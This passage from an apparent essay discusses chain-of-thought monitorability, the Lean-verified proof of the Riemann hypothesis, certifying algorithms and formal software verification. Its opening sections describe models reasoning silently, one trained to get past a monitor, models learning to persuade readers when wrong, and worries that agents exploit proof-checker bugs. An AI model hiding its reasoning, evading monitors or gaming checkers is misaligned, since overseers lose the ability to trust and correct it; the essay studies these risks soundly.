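Since then, models have come to depend less on written reasoning. Gould, Ward and colleagues had models answer more than 30,000 questions without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, could answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. That length of time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Models that are allowed to write out their reasoning can handle much longer tasks, and that ability has grown about twice as fast since GPT-4, so the hardest tasks still seem to require written reasoning.

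But a model that can do three minutes of human work without writing can leave out that much work between one sentence and the next. The reader must then either do the missing work herself or take the next sentence on trust. If the trend continues for three more years, the missing work could grow to 24 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, measures how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. A model that is good at either could more easily keep things from a reader. Performance without written reasoning improved as models became better at predicting text in their initial training, and some changes in model design also improved it. Control over written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that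 other models wrote.

Both are indirect measures, and a model that can hide its reasoning will not necessarily do so. Still, the researchers expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models. The finding is awkward because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals.

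The effect has already appeared in released models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models did. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models in general increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

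A reader who wants only a justification loses less when a model finds its answer silently, because the model can still write an argument for it afterwards, and she can check that argument as she would check anyone else's. People who need a report of how the model reached its answer lose more, such as an investigator asking why a system approved a fraudulent payment. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that such scrutiny is a condition of accountability and that developers should not give it up for more capable systems.

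### Whether training can keep reasoning readable

The decline may not be inevitable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests and grants the rest. Its reasoning carries one bit of information about the outcome if it always makes clear which the model will do, and none if readers can still only guess.

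Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing because of their training. One had been trained to write shorter chains of thought, one to get past a monitor, and one on artificial documents. The reasoning became more useful to monitors in all three cases. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports gains on three benchmarks for models that had not been degraded.

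The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. This avoids the most obvious way such training could backfire. But reasoning can make an answer perfectly predictable without revealing its cause. If a model takes answer C from a hint and writes three paragraphs on the merits of C, the reader can predict the answer without learning about the hint. A reward for informativeness gives the model no obvious reason to mention it.

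It is also unclear how written reasoning can serve as a justification when the reader is less capable than the AI that wrote it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three ways of training models to be easier to monitor, using twelve tasks in which researchers alter the input. The models have 4 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them), and the monitors have 32 to 120 billion. Every monitor is larger than every model it reads, whereas people supervising a superhuman system would be less capable than the system.

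OpenAI tries to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning because it expects that enough training pressure on them would make them less revealing. It has accidentally graded them in training several models and found no clear harm, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Kirchner and colleagues, who had a similar concern, suggested leaving the model's reasoning alone and training a second model to write the version for readers, as Kim and Lee later did.

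It seems right to keep the justification separate from the chain of thought. Developers can safely make a justification more readable, provided that somebody checks it, because its value lies in its content. Doing the same to a chain of thought can destroy its value as evidence of how the system works. A hospital that wants both a readable justification and that evidence should ask for two texts, and should not treat the justification as a record of how the system reached its decision.

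### What the reader can check alone

Experiments support both the view that readability can be trained and the view that training rewards persuasion, and the results are compatible. In each experiment, the researchers trained a model against a stand-in for human readers, and the effect carried over to real people. Kirchner's helpful prover became clearer to people who had no part in its training. Wen's programming model learned to pass two simple tests, and its wrong programs then got past students who wrote their own tests. The difference was that Kirchner's team knew the right answers and never rewarded the helpful prover for a wrong solution, even when the stand-in missed the error.

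For a task beyond human expertise, there may be no known correct answers to train on. A developer can sometimes wait for them, as with a forecast or a laboratory test. Otherwise it can train the model on problems that people have already solved and hope that it also writes checkable arguments for the rest. Kirchner and colleagues think this could work if the training covers many subjects, but they trained on only one and did not test the idea. If the developer instead asks people to rate answers that they can't evaluate, it rewards the model for winning their approval, and Wen's results suggest that the model will learn to convince people even when it is wrong.

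A reader usually can't find out which kind of training produced a text. The safest policy is to accept an argument only if she can check every step herself, because then she doesn't have to rely on the writer's honesty, its training or how much more it knows. The argument about the father's age passes this test if she compares each line with the question, but an argument that cites a statistic she can't look up fails it.

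In law and medicine, the policy requires people to check that the AI system's reasoning leaves out nothing important, as well as checking what it says. Suppose an AI system tells a lawyer that a clause in her client's lease is void. It quotes the clause, the statute and a court decision, and she confirms that all three are genuine and say what the system claims. The conclusion can still be wrong, because a later decision may have overruled the one it cited. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, since no further fact can undo a valid proof.

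A dishonest or merely well-trained writer will also tend to put its errors where the reader is weakest, so her false acceptance rate depends on the kind of error she catches least often rather than on her average. If she catches 99% of bad arithmetic but only 60% of misread questions, her false acceptance rate against a writer that has learned her weakness is closer to 40% than to 1%.

Length is a further problem. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a share *e* of sound steps, she will accept a sound argument of *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At 1%, she accepts 82% of sound arguments with 20 steps but only 13% of those with 200. She could go back over every step she doubts, but at 45 seconds a step, even one reading of the longer argument takes two and a half hours. A superhuman system may well produce arguments with thousands of steps, which she could never check reliably by hand even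 though each step is simple enough for her to follow.

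## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A computer can check an argument too long for any human to read if someone writes out every step in a language the computer can process. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in this form, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. Instead he posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of computer code. The files contain about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments.

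A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop and use Lean, the language of those files, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declares "full confidence" that it is correct. Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end. A rule that someone must understand a proof before anyone may rely on it would have kept mathematicians from relying on this one.

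The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula is wrong by only about 38,000, but before the proof nobody could rule out that it does much worse for larger numbers. The hypothesis implies that, once *x* reaches 2,657, the error is always below √*x* ln *x* / (8π), which is about 1.1 million at a trillion. Riemann expressed it through the zeta function, ζ(*s*), which encodes the primes. The hypothesis is that every complex number *s* for which ζ(*s*) = 0 has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

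### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs. In Lean, each natural number is either zero or the "next" number after another one. Two rules define addition: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + next(*m*) = next(*n* + *m*). To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, one applies the second rule twice and the first rule once:

2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

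A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules. Proofs about the zeta function need many more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same mechanical way. People and AI systems can use any method to find a proof because, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the kernel rejects any invalid proof the method produces. A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, like the factors of 8,051, and it works however clever or dishonest its author is.

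Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems that later proofs can reuse, so they don't have to start from the rules of addition. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such languages by hand. Hales led this work for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The translation took about 20 years of work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

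### Reading the statement

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their certification criteria.

Buzzard first asks whether the statement in the code means what mathematicians think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a version in Lean: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This version is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and most readers would think it was right.

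This slip would do little damage, because nobody could then prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally adds the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *a*ⁿ alone is bigger than *c*ⁿ, so the statement is trivially true. An AI system could prove it in a few lines, and the kernel would accept the proof because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it, "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements."

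For the Riemann hypothesis, this question was fairly easy to settle. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The statement is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Here too, a reader has to remember that *n* can be zero, so −2(*n* + 1) starts at −2. She also has to check that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly, but she can do all this without knowing anything about the proof.

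*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, points out that two files contain everything Alpöge claims to have proved. The other 175,185 files only support it. The two files cover the hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 11, 21, 31. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the original hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all five theorems and explains why their Lean statements match the usual ones.

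### Statements too long to read

Other statements are much harder to read. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the paper next to code that Lean accepts could easily think it did.

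Sometimes nobody has yet written the definitions that a statement needs. The Hodge conjecture is a problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. One proposed Lean version needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the problem. Anyone who wants to know whether a future proof settles the conjecture will have to read those lines or trust them.

The classification of finite simple groups is a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof that the list is complete. To understand the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to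 prove it.

The proof itself rules out some errors in the definitions. If the code had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But the proof doesn't protect against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be trivial, so someone still has to read the definitions to rule this out.

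Software can make the reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that shows each assumption of a Lean theorem next to the matching phrase in the original paper, and marks any that the paper never mentions. Its author can then confirm each assumption without reading the Lean proofs. This works well when the author knows the subject. If an AI system also invented the concepts in the statement, a person might have to learn a new field before she could tell whether the statement was interesting or empty. This difficulty is worse outside mathematics, where people often disagree about what a certificate ought to prove.

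### Building the code and comparing it with the statement

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from his files, because AI-written code could in theory delete them.

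*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled them with identical results.

A Lean proof can build successfully and still have gaps, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add a convenient assumption as a new axiom. Sutherland therefore had Lean list every axiom the theorems depend on. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof has no such gaps.

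The third question is whether the code proves the statement that people have read. A file might redefine the zeta function and then, thousands of lines later, display a theorem with the right name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains just the statement and relies only on Mathlib. A tool called Comparator and a second, independent tool each compared this file with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build were identical to the official ones.

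According to the Lean reference manual, Comparator's result is meaningful only if the statement in the separate file is correct and the sandbox is safe. So people still have to read that one short statement, but not the 17 million lines.

### When the checker is wrong

The last of Buzzard's questions is whether the proof relies on a fault in the kernel. This was pressing in July 2026 because Ramana Kumar had just "proved" in Lean that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, explains that Kumar's proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the proof.

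Paulson knew of no case in which an extra checker, which people recommend as a safeguard, had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand and their faults are unrelated, both will accept the same false proof only once in a million, but the second checker may add nothing if they share a fault.

More capable AI makes the problem worse in one respect. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that few such bugs were known before 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people then worried that an AI agent would look for a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but the checker still has to withstand such attempts.

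Lean's developers responded by adding four kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. Con-leche comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the software that translates it into instructions for the computer. Breitner therefore used AI to produce con-ron, a version in another programming language that relies on different translation software, so a false proof would have to get past both kernels.

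Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. This would matter only if a bug in that kernel hid a fault in con-leche and the same fault helped a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis pass, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel and several checkers by other programmers all accepted Alpöge's proof. Nanoda alone checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

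Two days after the announcement, a few of the longest checks were still running, and Buzzard was waiting for one of them. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It passed the full set of checks with all six kernels in about five hours.

Few human reviewers, if any, accept wrong proofs as rarely as Lean does. Lean constantly rejects wrong proofs, which is how AI systems learn that they need to try again. People don't have to understand more as proofs become longer or stranger, provided the theorem statement stays readable and developers fix kernel bugs faster than AI systems exploit them.

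### A correct theorem with a doubtful explanation

Lean checks the formal proof, which may differ from the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean accepted the result without having checked the argument they supplied.

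Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in the paper limits the size of a function by using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. In another step, both the estimate and the argument for it differ.

They think such differences result naturally from how AI systems translate proofs. The system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. Nothing in this process rewards the system for following the written argument, and if that argument contains a mistake, the system has to find another way to prove the theorem.

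Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They want mathematicians to review the paper as carefully as any other. Since the theorem is certain, a mismatch between the paper and the code arguably matters little to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but a student who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true could learn something false.

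Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof. The problem returns as soon as other people write one, because their explanations may contain mistakes even though the theorem is correct. Lean won't find those mistakes unless someone translates the explanations faithfully into Lean.

### What mathematicians gained

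The Association for Human Mathematics published its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the announcement, before the communities had certified the proof. It objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm its correctness with full certainty. It also accused AI companies of valuing technical validity above accountability and understanding, and of making research depend on machines that the companies control.

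The complaint about certainty is weak. Mathematicians have never had full certainty about long proofs, and the checks on this one were unusually thorough. After years of work on Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture, referees were only 99% certain of it, so he produced a formal version. Torres describes a closer comparison, a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. A colleague had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours readers using AI models found apparent problems in it, and Vakil updated the post to mention them.

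The Association is partly right about responsibility. The Lean and Mathlib communities took responsibility for the result by putting their names to the claim that the proof is correct, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat their checks without Anthropic's permission. But at the time nobody could answer the questions an author normally answers in a seminar, such as why the method works here and where else it might work.

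The Association's most persuasive point is that number theorists hoped a proof would teach them something new about prime numbers. Most of them already believed the hypothesis, and thousands of published results assumed it. On this view, Lean's confirmation that the hypothesis is true was the part of a proof they needed least.

Hales, writing six weeks before the proof, makes the best case for the other side. He cares that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilisation can rely on it. For these purposes, a theorem is useful as soon as it is certain. Results that assumed the hypothesis now no longer depend on a conjecture, whether or not the mathematicians who proved them can follow the proof's 17 million lines.

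Others have already begun to use the proof. Maier reports that volunteers combined it with earlier Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. For every *n* above 5,040, the sum is less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, just below the limit of about 39,878. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) uses the new theorem to limit how many zeros a large class of related functions can have in certain regions. Neither result required anyone to understand how Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis.

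Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has checked but describes this belief as basically an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, most mathematicians don't know that most of the theorems they cite are true. But they normally assume that the author and a few referees understood the proof, which they could not assume about the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

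### Who does the explaining

Several mathematicians have considered who should supply the missing explanations. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem should explain to the field what they did, including which steps required new ideas. She criticises OpenAI for releasing hundreds of papers without meeting this standard. Volunteers have started to do some of this work. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite OpenAI's papers, which can be hard to understand or lack citations. Alpöge has promised to write up and explain his proof himself.

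Volunteers may need better rewards. Sanderson (2026) observes in *If math is more than proof* that universities have long treated proofs as evidence of understanding, because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without learning something new. If AI can produce proofs that nobody understands, a proof becomes weaker evidence. Sanderson would give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians now receive it for solving an open problem.

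Sanderson's essay appeared on the blog of Terence Tao, a leading mathematician with similar priorities. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) looks for ways to use AI to improve human understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it. When three major AI-assisted results appeared on 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them in order of how well people had "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last. The checks soon made that proof one of the most thoroughly verified in the subject.

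### How much people understood by early December

Mathematicians began working to understand the proof within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three stages. The later stages use methods that number theorists know well.

They involve a sum over the primes and their powers up to some number *y*, minus the sum's expected size. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this difference. If a zero has real part *r*, the height of its wave grows like *y*ʳ. A zero with real part 0.6 would therefore add a wave that grows faster than √*y*. When *y* is 10²⁰, *y*⁰·⁶ is 100 times as large as √*y*.

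The first stage of the proof shows that, for any small number ε, a combination of such sums stays below *y* raised to the power ½ + 9ε, at least over certain long stretches of numbers. If ε is 0.005, the exponent is 0.545. A wave that grows like *y*⁰·⁶ would eventually exceed this limit, so no zero can have real part 0.6. The same reasoning, with a smaller ε if necessary, excludes every real part above ½. Nontrivial zeros come in symmetrical pairs, so one with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. This also excludes real parts below ½, except those of the trivial zeros.

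The hard part is proving that the ceiling exists. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about curves. It limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that equals zero several times over at each of them. An ordinary polynomial of degree 1,000 can be zero at up to 1,000 points, but if it has to be zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero "ten times over". According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repetition with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes up to a million, the chain would have on the order of a thousand links. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

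Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, tried to turn the code into mathematics that his colleagues could read. With the help of three AI systems, he wrote 164 pages by 21 November and expanded them to 265 the next day. His draft shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two further estimates, and it proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. The Lean code contains a complete proof, so the theorem itself has no gaps, but the unproved hypotheses show how much of the argument had not yet been explained in ordinary mathematics.

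The compact edition of Sernau's version has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Reading one line a minute, 40 hours a week, would take about 140 years for Alpöge's code and 32 weeks for the compact edition. Few people could keep up that pace with such dense code, and someone who read every line might still not see why the argument works. But the speed of the reduction supports Alpöge's prediction that the proof would become much simpler.

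On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge for the talk described in Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By then specialists understood exactly what the theorem says and could explain why the main inequality implies it. They also had a map of the ideas behind that inequality and a list of the claims that still needed proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's draft still relied on the Lean code to prove those claims.

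## Certificates for schedules, software and model outputs

Mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis after reading one short statement, because that statement specifies exactly what a correct proof must establish. People can define the right answer just as exactly for some practical decisions, such as choosing a production plan or an exam timetable. A computer that plans far better than any human can then supply a certificate that an ordinary employee can check.

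### A plan that a clerk can confirm

An invented workshop makes tables and chairs. A batch of either takes one day, and the workshop has four working days this week and enough wood for three batches of tables. A batch of tables earns €3,000 and a batch of chairs €2,000. If *x* and *y* are the numbers of batches, neither of them negative, the task is to

maximise 3*x* + 2*y* subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *x* ≤ 3.

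The planning software proposes three batches of tables and one of chairs, worth €11,000. A clerk can easily see that this plan fits the time and the wood. To show that no other plan earns more, the software adds two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Doubling the first limit gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8, and adding the second gives

3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left side is what a plan earns in thousands of euros, so no permitted plan can earn more than €11,000. The clerk needed only one multiplication and one addition to confirm that the software's plan is the best, and does not need to know how the software found the plan or the multipliers.

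Mathematicians call problems of this kind linear programs. In general, the task is to maximise *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, where *x* is now the whole list of quantities to choose. The certificate is a list *u* of multipliers, none of them negative, for which *A*ᵀ*u* ≥ *c*. Then

*c*·*x* ≤ *u*·*Ax* ≤ *u*·*b*,

so *u*·*b* is a ceiling on every permitted plan. A theorem called strong duality guarantees that whenever a best plan exists, some list of multipliers gives a ceiling exactly equal to its value. A plan with a million limits needs a million multipliers, but a simple program can still check them quickly.

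McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues call a program that supplies such evidence with every answer a certifying algorithm (*Certifying Algorithms*, 2010). They know of more than 100 and argue that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. They require that the user understand why the evidence proves the answer, in addition to having a simple procedure for checking it. The user does not need to understand why such evidence always exists, so the clerk does not need to understand strong duality, whose proof is much harder than the sum above.

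This approach also avoids some of the conflict over trade secrets that arose in CK's case. Mehlhorn notes in slides also called *Certifying Algorithms* that a company can keep its program secret and publish only the checker.

The certificate proves that the plan is best for the limits and prices that someone entered. If the varnish on the tables needs an extra day to dry and nobody entered it, the plan will fail even though the arithmetic is correct. A clerk who knows the workshop would probably notice the missing day.

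### When nobody knows a short certificate

A school wants to hold its exams in two sessions, morning and afternoon, so that no pupil has two exams at once. If this is possible, software can print the timetable, and staff can check it for clashes. If it is impossible, the software can point to a ring of exams in which each clashes with the next. For example, some pupils take both history and French, others French and biology, others biology and music, others music and art, and others art and history. Neighbouring exams in the ring must be in different sessions, so if history is in the morning, biology and art must be too. But art clashes with history. Any ring with an odd number of exams rules out a two-session timetable in the same way, and McConnell and colleagues use it as their first example of a certificate. The head teacher can see that the ring makes the timetable impossible without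 knowing that every impossible case contains an odd ring.

With three sessions, a working timetable is just as easy to check, but nobody knows of a type of short proof that covers every case where no timetable works. Sixty exams can be divided among three sessions in about 4 × 10²⁸ ways, and a program may have to work through a very long series of cases to rule them all out. Most computer scientists believe that some impossible timetabling problems have no short proof of impossibility, because if they all did, so would the impossible versions of thousands of other hard problems.

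Plans that allow only whole numbers raise the same difficulty, since the multipliers may give a ceiling that no whole-number plan reaches. That ceiling can still be useful. If a delivery company's plan saves €96,000 and the ceiling is €100,000, the manager knows that no other plan can save more than an extra €4,000.

A checker who can ask questions can verify more. Suppose a wine merchant says that two wines taste different, but his customer can't tell them apart. Out of his sight, she tosses a coin to choose one of the wines, then pours him a glass and asks which it is. She repeats this 20 times. If he can't tell the wines apart either, his chance of being right every time is less than one in a million. So if he is right every time, she can be confident that the wines taste different, even though she still can't taste the difference herself.

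Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) cites Adi Shamir's theorem that such questioning can settle any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes the timetable with three sessions. However, the computer answering the questions may need an astronomical amount of time. Some practical tools still use the idea. For example, *iSMC* (2026) checks whether a system's design can ever reach a forbidden state and certifies its results by interactive proof.

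### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Programmers often test software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but cannot cover every possible input, because the number of inputs smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem turned such tests into theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs, each of which passes its input to some part of a library. The proofs show that for every input under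 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of any condition written into the test.

Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the results. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The project took a few weeks, whereas experts had needed years for much smaller pieces of software.

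The guarantee applies only to the 239 test programs, so a library may still have bugs that none of them reach. It also assumes that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Most laptops use other processors, which need different compiled code. A week later, the security firm Zellic extended this kind of work to x86, a much more common family of processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the first published proof that covers everything an ordinary x86 program does under Linux.

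Even without these limits, a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy the theorem unless a test checked the picture's orientation. Proving that software does its job requires a written description of that job. For some software, one has long existed. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format matches the format's published standard.

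Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the messaging app Signal. It proves security properties of the compiled code of Signal's main library, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because Lean's kernel checks them. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people do have to trust, which state the security properties and describe how the processor works. Reading those at one line a minute would take about 11 weeks of full-time work. That is a lot, but an expert team could do it, and the number of lines to read need not grow when the proofs do.

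### What people still have to trust

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes the optimists' case. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. He would also choose AI code that has been proved correct over handwritten code.

This is convincing when the property is stated correctly and concerns the software that will actually run. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains how both conditions can fail. When an AI system translates a program into mathematics and proves something about the translation, the proof applies only to the translation. In one test the paper describes, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that helps groups of servers stay in agreement. Claude returned more or less the general method from the research paper that Etcd builds on. The result passed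 every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both avoided much of this risk by proving properties of the compiled instructions, so they did not have to trust a translation of the source code or the compiler that produced the instructions. They still had to trust their descriptions of the processor and, in Anthropic's case, of Linux.

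A verified program can also rely on faulty software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a compression program that had a correctness proof in Lean. The fuzzing uncovered a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. The theorem was true, but it did not cover the runtime.

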